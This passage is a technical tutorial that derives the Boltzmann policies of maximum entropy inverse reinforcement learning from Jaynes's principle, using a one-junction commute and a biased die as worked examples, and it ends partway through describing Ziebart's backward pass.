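# Maximum entropy derivation of Boltzmann policies in inverse reinforcement learning

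## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, and the ambiguity left open in 2004

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a numerical score to what happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that scores highest. In IRL, an observer watches a demonstrator, a person or machine, and searches for reward functions that would explain what the demonstrator did. IRL suits tasks such as driving, which most adults can demonstrate but hardly anyone can write down as a formula.

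The observer needs an assumption that links reward to behaviour. The usual choice is a Boltzmann policy, under which the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its value. An option worth one unit more than another is then about 2.7 times as likely, and even bad options keep some probability. A well-known justification for the exponential is the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for what an observer should believe when the data leave several answers open. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called a formulation based on this rule the most popular one in IRL. Researchers brought the rule into the field in 2008 to resolve an ambiguity that work from 2004 had left open.

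### A commute with one junction

A driver goes from Home to Work every morning. At Home she can take the back road, which leads straight to Work, or join the motorway. After one mile the motorway reaches a Junction, where she can exit and finish on local streets or stay on for a second mile to Work. The back road uses 0 miles of motorway, the early exit uses 1, and the full motorway route uses 2.

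Home, Junction and Work are the *states*, and the options at each are the *actions*. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. On this map, every transition probability is 0 or 1. If police closed the motorway entrance one morning in ten and sent cars down the back road, joining the motorway would lead to the Junction with probability 0.9 and to Work with probability 0.1. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

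A *path* is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as Home, join, Junction, exit, Work. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The probability of a path $\tau$ is the product of everything that has to happen along it:

$$p(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

If the driver joins the motorway on two mornings in three and exits early on half of those, she takes the early exit with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

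The *horizon* is the number of decisions in a path, here at most two. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward two steps ahead is multiplied by 0.81. A process that never ends needs $\gamma$ below 1, because otherwise the total reward could grow without limit. The commute ends, so $\gamma = 1$ works.

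A *feature* is a measurable quantity attached to a state or an action. A reward is linear in the features if it is a weighted sum of them, $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ the weights. Summing each feature along a path (with discounting, if $\gamma$ is below 1) gives the path's feature counts, and the path's reward is the sum of those counts weighted by $w$. The commute has a single feature, miles of motorway, and $w$ is the value the driver places on each mile, which can be negative. Real applications use more features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) treated the roads around Pittsburgh as a decision process with over 300,000 states and described each path by 22 counts, including miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

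Given a reward, the best policy follows from the Bellman equation. The optimal value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of carrying on as well as possible:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

We solve it backwards from the end. With $w = 1$, staying on at the Junction is worth 1 and exiting is worth 0, so the maximum there is 1. At Home, joining the motorway is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and the back road is worth 0, so the driver takes the full motorway every morning. With $w = -1$, the best she can do at the Junction is 0, so joining is worth −1 and she takes the back road every morning. Because she always chooses the option with the maximum value, a small change in $w$ can switch her route completely. Cutting $w$ from 1 to 0.01 doesn't change her route, but cutting it slightly further, to −0.01, moves her from the full motorway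 to the back road.

### Running the problem backwards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by watching an optimal controller. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes, where the task is to find the reward given the states, actions, transition probabilities and an optimal policy.

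They began by describing every reward that fits. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list $R$ with one number per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy and $P_a$ the table for always taking action $a$. The total discounted reward from each state onward, under the demonstrator's policy, is $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$. For the policy to be optimal, no other action may lead to a better next state on average. The reward of the present state is the same whatever she does, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is the condition, as Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, that for every action $a$

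$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for any policy. A driver who is indifferent to every road cannot choose badly, so indifference explains whatever she does. A problem is ill-posed when the data do not determine a single answer, and IRL is ill-posed even for an observer who knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. Cao and colleagues point out another family of solutions. If the demonstrator has one best action in each state, any reward that is positive for that action and zero for every other action also explains the policy.

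Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, and they compare this to choosing between dollars and cents. Adding a constant needs care when paths end, as *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) warns for episodic problems. In the commute, suppose $w = -1$, so that the back road is best, and add 2 to the reward of every action. The back road now earns 2, the full motorway also earns 2, and the early exit earns (−1 + 2) + (0 + 2) = 3. The early exit is now the best route, because the two longer routes receive the added 2 twice.

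Other ambiguity can make predictions in new environments unreliable. Suppose the driver takes the full motorway every day. She may like motorways, or she may dislike the traffic lights on the other two routes. Both rewards fit her behaviour, but they lead to different predictions about what she will do when the city builds a new road with no motorway and no lights. Amin and Singh propose watching the same demonstrator in several environments. An observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a few to identify the reward, apart from its units, unless the true reward is constant. Most observers have only one environment and cannot choose it.

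Random behaviour removes only part of the ambiguity, even though the odds between two actions could reveal how much better one of them is. Cao and colleagues studied demonstrators who randomise in a regular way and counted the unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ numbers, but a policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. The driver has two choices at Home and two at the Junction, which gives the observer two independent probabilities to determine four rewards. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common behavioural models in the field.

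Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, under which the margin is zero. But it gives no reason to think that real demonstrators have wide-margin rewards, and it assumes that they behave optimally. Suppose a driver averages one mile of motorway a day. A positive weight $w$ would have her drive two miles every morning, and a negative one would have her drive none. Her behaviour is optimal only if the weight is zero, so the degenerate reward is the only one that fits.

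### Matching the counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the goal to finding a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's. They wanted a machine to drive on a highway, but although they could drive, they could not say with any confidence how much weight a safe following distance should carry relative to speed or a preference for the middle lane. Matching the demonstrator's performance does not require finding these weights.

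Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the expected discounted feature counts of a policy $\pi$, and $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's. The proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

$$\mu(\pi) = \mu_E \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; w\cdot\mu(\pi) = w\cdot\mu_E \quad \text{for every } w$$

The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation, and equal counts give equal expected reward. If the driver and an imitator each average one mile, both earn $w$ per morning on average, whether $w$ is 3 or −50. Ziebart and colleagues note that matching the counts is also necessary for equal expected reward under every choice of weights. If the counts differ, setting the weights to $\mu_E - \mu(\pi)$ makes the demonstrator earn more than the imitator by the squared length of that difference.

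If the weights have length at most 1 and the imitator's counts lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, the two expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$. The observer must estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging over demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng prove how many are enough. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 unit (the total reward can be at most 10) and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer may suffice.

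This guarantee depends on the reward being linear in the features. Suppose the driver enjoys the first mile of motorway (+1) and finds the second tiresome (−1). She takes the early exit every day and earns 1. An imitator who alternates between the other two routes, one with no motorway and one with two miles of it, matches her average of one mile but earns 0. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss from such a misfit grows at most in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation, which is reassuring only if the features are well chosen.

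### Many distributions, one average

Suppose all the observer has is the average of one mile. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the back road, the early exit and the full motorway. They must sum to 1, and feature matching requires $p_1 + 2p_2 = 1$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $p_0 = p_2$, and nothing else constrains them. Any split of the form $(q,\ 1-2q,\ q)$ with $q$ between 0 and 1/2 will do:

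| Back road (0 miles) | Early exit (1 mile) | Full motorway (2 miles) | Average miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under a reward linear in motorway miles, every row earns the same, so any row serves Abbeel and Ng's purpose equally well. But the rows lead to very different predictions about the driver. The chance that she exits early tomorrow ranges from 0 to 1, and the chance that she passes the Junction ranges from 1/2 to 1. The match is unique only at the extremes, because she must take the full motorway every day to average 2 and the back road every day to average 0.

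Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does return an answer, but the choice depends on the randomly picked policy it starts from, not on evidence about the driver. It looks for weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and repeats until no weights give the demonstrator more than a small margin. It then mixes the policies it has found by choosing one at random before the trip and following it throughout. If it starts with the back road, a weight of +1 favours the driver, and the optimal policy for that weight is the full motorway. No weight then puts her ahead of both policies, so the output is a 50/50 mix of the two, the last row of the table. If it starts with the early exit, the counts match at once and the output is the first row. A driver who took the early exit every day could thus end up with a model that gives her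 actual route a probability of zero.

Ziebart and colleagues criticised the 2004 work for offering no way to resolve this ambiguity. They worried that a matching distribution may favour some routes over others in ways the feature counts do not imply, as a coin flip between the two extreme routes does. The observer knows the three routes and the one-mile average, but these do not determine which matching distribution to choose.

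## Jaynes's principle from 1957 to 2004: why the answer is exponential

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for situations like this one, where many distributions fit what the observer knows. The rule is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon had introduced nine years earlier in his mathematical theory of communication. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is

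$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

with natural logarithms and with $0 \log 0$ counting as zero. The quantity $-\log p_i$ is the *log-loss*, the penalty for a prediction that gave probability $p_i$ to what then happened. A prediction of 1 costs nothing if it comes true, a prediction of 1/2 costs 0.69 and a prediction of 1/100 costs 4.6. Entropy is therefore the average log-loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely.

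The six distributions in the commuter's table have entropies of 0, 0.64, 1.04, 1.10, 1.05 and 0.69, from top to bottom. Jaynes's rule picks the fourth row, with a probability of 1/3 for each route.

*Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, from SFI Press, explains that equal probabilities are the least prejudiced choice in total ignorance, and that an inference from partial knowledge should use all the available information and nothing else. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, started from the requirement that two people with the same information assign the same probabilities. His maximum entropy rule applies only to information he called testable, meaning that any proposed distribution clearly agrees or disagrees with it. For example, an average of one mile is testable, but a report that "Jones was very pleased" at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100 is not.

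Josiah Willard Gibbs had done this calculation in 1902, long before Jaynes stated the rule in 1957, to derive the probabilities of a physical system's states from its average energy. According to Jaynes, Gibbs never clearly explained why entropy was the right quantity to maximise, and physicists argued over his method for sixty years.

### From a fixed average to an exponential

Suppose that each outcome $i$ has a number $f_i$ attached to it, such as its miles of motorway, and that the observer knows the average $F$. The task is to maximise $H(p)$ subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and $\sum_i p_i f_i = F$. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles this by adding each constraint to the objective with an unknown coefficient, its multiplier:

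$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i + \lambda\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big) + \theta\Big(\sum_i p_i f_i - F\Big)$$

At the maximum, a small change in any $p_i$ leaves $\mathcal{L}$ unchanged to first order. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives

$$-\log p_i - 1 + \lambda + \theta f_i = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log p_i = \theta f_i + (\lambda - 1)$$

The term $\lambda - 1$ is the same for every outcome, so its only job is to make the probabilities sum to 1. Taking exponentials of both sides and normalising gives

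$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta f_i}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_j e^{\theta f_j}$$

Physicists call $Z$ the partition function. The exponential appears because the derivative of $-p\log p$ contains $\log p$, while the constraint on the average contributes a term proportional to $f_i$. The logarithm of the probability is therefore linear in $f_i$, and one more unit of $f$ multiplies the probability by $e^\theta$, whatever the initial value of $f$.

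This solution is the only maximum. Entropy is strictly concave, so an even mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their two entropies. If two different matching distributions both had the maximum entropy, their even mixture would also match and would have more entropy than either.

The remaining step is to find $\theta$. The average of $f$ under the formula equals the derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$, and it increases with $\theta$ because its derivative is the variance of $f$. Exactly one $\theta$ therefore fits any average strictly between the smallest and largest $f_i$. If the average equals one of these extremes, such as two miles in the commute, $\theta$ diverges, because every finite $\theta$ gives the other routes a positive probability.

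If several averages are known, each gets its own multiplier, and $\theta f_i$ becomes a weighted sum. Jaynes points out that redundant information does no harm, because an average the observer would have predicted anyway gets a multiplier of zero. If the averages contradict each other, the equations have no solution.

### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes posed the standard exercise in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* repeats it. The exercise is to assign a probability to each face of a die on the next toss, given only that many past tosses averaged 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5.

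Here $f_i$ is the number of spots. Trying values of $\theta$ until the average comes to 4.5 gives $\theta \approx 0.371$, and $e^{0.371} \approx 1.45$, so each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the face with one fewer spot. The table also shows the result if the observer minimises the sum of the squared probabilities, another measure of spread, instead of maximising entropy.

| Face | Fair die | Maximum entropy, average 4.5 | Smallest sum of squares, average 4.5 |
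|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.347 | 0.310 |

Both rules spread the probability over all six faces, and both match the average. But the sum of squares has a derivative proportional to $p$ instead of $\log p$, so its probabilities rise in a straight line, by about 0.057 per face. Wanting to be noncommittal therefore doesn't lead to an exponential without a reason to prefer Shannon's entropy to other measures of spread. Jaynes knew of the complaint that any other convex function would have done as well, and he responded to it in part of his 1968 paper.

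The entropy falls only from 1.79 for the fair die to 1.61, and an observer who bets on a six will still lose about 65% of the time. Jaynes claimed reliable predictions only where the maximum-entropy distribution is sharply peaked, as it is for a gas, which has an enormous number of microscopic states. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) examines where the analogy between the die and physics fails.

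### The same multiplier by maximum likelihood

A statistician might reach the same numbers by another route. She assumes from the start that the probabilities have the form $e^{\theta f_i}/Z(\theta)$ and picks the $\theta$ that makes the observed tosses most probable. If the tosses $x_1, \dots, x_N$ have average $\bar f$, the average log-probability per toss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_n) = \theta \bar f - \log Z(\theta)$$

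Its derivative is $\bar f - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f]$, the observed average minus the model's average. This is zero exactly when the two averages agree, which is the constraint Jaynes imposed. The second derivative is minus the variance, so this point is a maximum. Dudík (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation and Modeling Geographic Distributions of Species*, calls the two methods formally equivalent. The two problems are dual, and their optimal values differ only in sign. For the die, the highest average log-probability is −1.61 and the greatest entropy is 1.61.

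The equivalence holds only within the exponential family. If the statistician allowed any distribution, maximum likelihood would return the observed frequencies. The fitted exponential and its score alone also don't show whether the exponential form was a good choice. Suppose the tosses alternated 4, 5, 4, 5. The average is 4.5, so the fitted $\theta$ is 0.371 and the average log-probability is −1.61, the same as for tosses that covered all six faces with the same average. A model that gave probability 1/2 to each of 4 and 5 would have scored −0.69.

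### Counting sequences

Jaynes defended his rule by counting. Take $N$ repetitions and let $m_i$ be the number of times outcome $i$ occurs. The number of different sequences with those counts is

$$W = \frac{N!}{m_1!\, m_2! \cdots m_n!}$$

For large $N$, Stirling's approximation $\log N! \approx N \log N - N$ turns this into

$$\frac{1}{N}\log W \approx -\sum_i \frac{m_i}{N}\log\frac{m_i}{N}$$

which is the entropy of the observed frequencies. The frequencies with the greatest entropy are the ones that can come about in the most ways.

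Thirty mornings of the commute can total thirty motorway miles in many ways. Only one sequence consists entirely of early exits. About 155 million sequences split evenly between the back road and the full motorway, 7.6 billion have twenty early exits and five of each other route, and 5.6 trillion have ten of each route. The ratio between the numbers of sequences that produce two sets of frequencies grows exponentially with $N$, at a rate equal to the difference in their entropies. In the die example, the exponential and straight-line columns look alike, and their entropies differ by only 0.018. Over a thousand tosses, the exponential frequencies can still arise in tens of millions of times as many ways as the straight-line ones.

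We can infer probabilities from counts of sequences only if every sequence was equally likely before the average became known. This assumption holds for a fair die. If we roll one a thousand times and repeat the experiment many times, nearly all the runs that average 4.5 will have frequencies close to those in the maximum-entropy column. The assumption need not hold for a loaded die, and whether it holds for people is a separate question.

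Jaynes himself noted that the maximum-entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely only if the observer's information includes every constraint at work in the experiment. He imagined a Mr. A who knows two averages and a Mr. B who knows a third as well. They will generally predict different frequencies, so at least one will be wrong, and possibly both. His historical example was Gibbs's calculation, whose predictions for quantities such as heat capacities disagreed with experiment in 1900. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, which is part of quantum theory. Jaynes concluded that the rule is most useful when it fails, because the failure gives a clue to what the observer didn't know. This is a good argument for using the rule to discover missing constraints, but a weaker one for trusting any particular exponential before checking it against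 experiment.

### Consistency axioms

Shore and Johnson (1980), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy and the Principle of Minimum Cross-Entropy*, derived the principle from consistency requirements, without using frequencies. They asked which procedures for turning known averages into a distribution always give the same answer to the same problem, and they laid down four axioms. The procedure must give a unique answer. The answer must not depend on the choice of coordinates. The answer must also be the same whether the observer treats independent systems separately or together, and whether she treats a separate subset of outcomes on its own or as part of the whole. They proved that maximising any function other than entropy breaks an axiom, unless that function always peaks at the same distribution.

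The axiom about independent systems rules out minimising the sum of squares. Suppose two drivers each take the motorway on 80% of mornings and the back road on the rest, and the observer knows nothing else about them. Either rule gives each driver, considered separately, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For the pair, maximum entropy multiplies these, so both drivers take the back road on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of mornings. Minimising the sum of squares over the four joint outcomes gives that outcome a probability of zero. The observer would have to conclude, without evidence, that each driver avoids the back road whenever the other takes it. Jaynes had argued in 1968 that an observer with no information about correlations should not assume any.

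Critics disagreed over what this axiom requires. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, Uffink (1995) argued that consistency allows a family of alternatives to maximum entropy. In *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, Jizba and Korbel (2019) likewise found a one-parameter class of entropies that satisfies the Shore and Johnson axioms. The main question is whether an observer who has no evidence of a connection between the drivers may assume they are independent. If the axiom applies only when she already knows they are independent, the sum of squares satisfies it. The joint probabilities are then products, so the sum of their squares is the product of the two separate sums, and minimising it gives the same answer as treating each driver alone.

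So the axioms imply the exponential form only under the stronger reading. That reading seems a reasonable default for two strangers' commutes. It would be wrong for drivers who listen to the same traffic report, though the observer could not tell this from the data.

### A game against the worst case

Another defence treats the observer as a forecaster guarding against the worst case. She announces a distribution, an opponent picks the true one from all those with the known average $F$, and she incurs the expected log-loss. Flemming Topsøe showed in 1979 that she minimises her worst-case loss by announcing the distribution with maximum entropy. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, extended the result to other losses and decision problems, and in 2010 IRL researchers proved a version for sequences of decisions.

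For a single choice the proof is short. Let $p^*_i = e^{\theta f_i}/Z(\theta)$ be the exponential distribution with average $F$. If the forecaster announces $p^*$ and the truth is $p$, her expected log-loss is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log p^*_i = \log Z(\theta) - \theta \sum_i p_i f_i = \log Z(\theta) - \theta F$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the true distribution, so her expected loss is the same whichever permitted $p$ the opponent picks. Since $p^*$ is one of the permitted choices, that loss must be $H(p^*)$.

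Now suppose that she announces some other distribution $q$ and the opponent picks $p^*$. Because $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$,

$$\sum_i p^*_i \log\frac{q_i}{p^*_i} \;\le\; \sum_i p^*_i\Big(\frac{q_i}{p^*_i} - 1\Big) = \sum_i q_i - \sum_i p^*_i = 0$$

with equality only if $q = p^*$. (If $q$ gives some outcome a probability of zero, the loss is infinite and there is nothing to prove.) Moving terms across, $-\sum_i p^*_i \log q_i$ is greater than $H(p^*)$. Any other announcement therefore has a worse worst case than $p^*$.

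In the die problem, the exponential forecast has an expected log loss of 1.61 nats per toss for every die that averages 4.5. The straight-line forecast has an expected loss of 1.94 nats if the die shows only ones and sixes, 30% and 70% of the time. A forecast of half fours and half fives has an infinite expected loss for any die that sometimes shows another face.

This argument assumes nothing about how the data arose beyond the average itself, and it is the strongest of the three for an observer who wants a safe prediction. But it depends on the choice of log-loss. If the forecaster is instead penalised by the squared error of her probabilities, known as the Brier score, the same kind of proof shows that the safest prediction is the one in the straight-line column of the table. In Grünwald and Dawid's general theory, each loss has its own version of entropy. One reason to favour log-loss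 is that its total over a series of predictions is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the whole series. But a forecaster whose errors have different consequences can reasonably choose another loss, and she will generally get another formula.

The guarantee also covers only the forecaster's losses. She loses 1.61 per toss on the alternating die from before, as the theorem implies, but her forecast still describes that die poorly.

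### When the average is only an estimate

So far $F$ has been an exact expected value under the true distribution. In practice the observer has only a sample, and a sample average is not an expected value. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference and the Foundations of Physics*, includes confusion between the two in his list of the method's pitfalls. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that setting expectations equal to sample averages is only one of several ways to turn data into constraints, and he finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory.

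If two tosses of a die come up 3 and 6, their average is 4.5, and the maximum entropy rule gives a six a probability of 0.347 on the next toss. It would give the same probability after a million tosses with that average. But the average of two tosses of a fair die has a standard deviation of 1.2, so 4.5 is not unusual. With a hundred tosses the standard deviation is 0.17, and an average of 4.5 would be strong evidence that the die is loaded. In the most extreme case, a single toss that comes up six, the rule gives a six a probability of 1 on every later toss.

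The natural repair is a tolerance. The observer requires only that the model's average lie within some distance $\epsilon$ of the sample average, and maximises entropy under that looser condition. The answer is still exponential, but the multiplier now maximises

$$\theta \bar f - \log Z(\theta) - \epsilon\,|\theta|$$

This is the likelihood from before, minus a penalty for large multipliers. If $\theta$ is positive at the maximum, setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbb{E}_\theta[f] = \bar f - \epsilon$, so the fitted average is at the end of the permitted range nearest the fair die's average of 3.5. With a sample average of 4.5 and a tolerance of 0.5, the fitted die averages 4.0, the multiplier falls from 0.371 to 0.175 and the probability of a six falls to 0.247. With a tolerance of 1 or more, the fair die is within range and $\theta$ is zero.

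Statisticians call such penalties regularisation and use them to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. *Maximum entropy distribution estimation with generalized regularization* (Dudík and Schapire, 2006) gives a unified account that covers the absolute-value penalty above, squared penalties and combinations of the two, with guarantees on how well the fitted distribution performs. With Steven Phillips, Dudík and Schapire applied the method to species' geographic ranges in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (2007).

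This answers the objection in practice, but setting the tolerance still requires a judgement about sampling error that Jaynes's rule doesn't supply. A Bayesian would make that judgement by assigning prior probabilities to the possible loadings of the die and updating them with each toss. Whether the two approaches conflict is an old dispute, and Uffink argues that much of it depends on how one builds the constraint. Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, describe cases in which maximising entropy instead of using Bayesian updating gives results that seem unacceptable. A published reply, *On an objective basis for the maximum entropy principle*, defends the maximum-entropy answer to their main example and questions their Bayesian analysis.

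### Who draws up the list of options

Tolerances do nothing about a different difficulty: the answer depends on how the observer divides up the possibilities. Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 80% of mornings. Let $f$ be 1 for the motorway and 0 for anything else, so that $F = 0.8$. If the observer lists one alternative, the formula gives

$$\frac{e^\theta}{e^\theta + 1} = 0.8 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

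Suppose a second observer notices that the back road forks around a pond and lists the two sides as separate routes. She has the same data, but her formula is

$$\frac{e^\theta}{e^\theta + 2} = 0.8 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \log 8 \approx 2.08$$

An observer who reads the multiplier as the strength of the driver's preference now finds it 50% larger, even though the driver's habits haven't changed. With ten alternatives the multiplier would be $\log 40$, about 3.69. If the first observer keeps her multiplier of $\log 4$ and adds the fork to her list, her predictions also become less accurate, because she will predict the motorway on only 4/6, or 67%, of mornings.

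The usual reply is to replace entropy with *relative entropy*, which measures spread relative to a starting distribution $m$ rather than equal probabilities. The observer minimises $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/m_i)$, and the same derivation gives $p_i \propto m_i\, e^{\theta f_i}$. If $m$ assigns 1/2 to the motorway and 1/4 to each side of the pond, the multiplier returns to $\log 4$. Shore and Johnson's axioms also cover this version, and ordinary maximum entropy is the special case in which $m$ is uniform.

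But the observer then has to justify her choice of $m$, and she can't do that from the average of the data. Jaynes acknowledged the problem for continuous quantities, which have no natural list of possibilities. Suppose an observer knows only that a sixty-mile drive took between one and two hours. If she treats every duration as equally likely, the chance that the average speed was below 45 miles per hour is 2/3. If she treats every speed between 30 and 60 as equally likely, it is 1/2. Jaynes proposed to settle such cases by symmetry. The observer finds the changes of description that leave the problem the same, and requires that they leave the starting distribution the same too. This works for some standard problems in physics and statistics, such as an unknown location or scale.

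A road network has no obvious symmetry of that kind. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a driver who commutes from Home to Work. The observer gives the back road a probability of 1/3 if they list the three complete routes, but 1/2 if they list the two turns available at Home.

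## 2008: maximum entropy over whole paths

Ziebart and colleagues applied Jaynes's maximum entropy principle to a single distribution over every path from start to destination, as they had proposed in a 2007 workshop abstract.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a solution that maximum entropy avoids. A model could match a driver's monthly total of 136.3 interstate miles and 12 bridges by avoiding both on every trip except one, and circling the interstate for 136 miles on that trip. Maximum entropy instead spreads the miles and bridges over many trips.

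### The multiplier becomes a reward

On a map where every action has a certain outcome, the driver's choices settle the whole path. Each path $\tau$ is then an outcome in Jaynes's sense, and its feature counts $f_\tau$ take the place of the number of spots on a die. The exponential formula carries over with one multiplier per feature:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\tau'}}$$

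(When outcomes are random, luck also affects the path, and the formula needs more care.)

Suppose the commuter's average rises to 1.5 miles. Writing $x$ for $e^\theta$, feature matching requires

$$\frac{x + 2x^2}{1 + x + x^2} = 1.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x^2 - x - 3 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \approx 2.30,\;\; \theta \approx 0.83$$

The back road gets a probability of 0.116, the early exit 0.268 and the full motorway 0.616.

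So far $\theta$ is only the number that makes the averages agree. $\theta \cdot f_\tau$ has the same form as a linear reward, and Ziebart and colleagues call $\theta$ the reward weights, but the entropy calculation doesn't require this interpretation. If an employer's rota sent a driver to the early exit on half her mornings and along the full motorway on the other half, she would also average 1.5 miles and get a multiplier of 0.83, regardless of her own preferences.

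The 2004 guarantee of equal expected reward doesn't depend on the name either. According to the 2007 abstract, it holds even when the demonstrator's exact reward cannot be determined from the data.

If we do read $\theta \cdot f_\tau$ as the reward of a path, two consequences follow. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely, because the odds between two paths depend only on the difference in their rewards:

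$$\frac{P(\tau_1)}{P(\tau_2)} = e^{\theta \cdot f_{\tau_1} - \theta \cdot f_{\tau_2}}$$

A path worth 3 more than another is about 20 times as likely, wherever the two paths separate.

The formula can break down on a network with loops, which has infinitely many paths. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks as often as she likes, at a cost of $c$ per lap. There are $2^n$ ways to make $n$ laps, each with weight $e^{-cn}$, so the total weight is the sum of $(2e^{-c})^n$ over all $n$. This is finite only if $c$ exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. At a cost of 0.5, each lap lowers a path's weight, but the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink, so the total is infinite and the probabilities are undefined. Limiting path length prevents this.

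### Two passes through the network

The observer finds $\theta$ by maximum likelihood. The gradient of the average log-probability is, as with the die, the observed average minus the model's:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, f_\tau$$

where $\tilde f$ is the demonstrator's average feature counts. Starting from $\theta = 0$, the model expects 1 mile and the commuter drives 1.5, so the gradient is 0.5 and $\theta$ should rise. At $\theta = 1$ the model expects 1.58 miles, so $\theta$ should fall. The search settles at 0.83, and it cannot get stuck on the way because the likelihood has no lesser peaks.

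The sum over paths is hard to compute directly because there can be so many paths. Thirty junctions in a row, with two roads from each to the next, have only 60 roads but more than a billion paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by making two passes through the network, a method similar to one researchers already used to label sequences such as the words in a sentence.

The *backward pass* starts at the destination. It computes a weight $Z_s$ for each state, equal to the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all the ways of finishing the trip from there. The destination has a weight of 1, and for every other state

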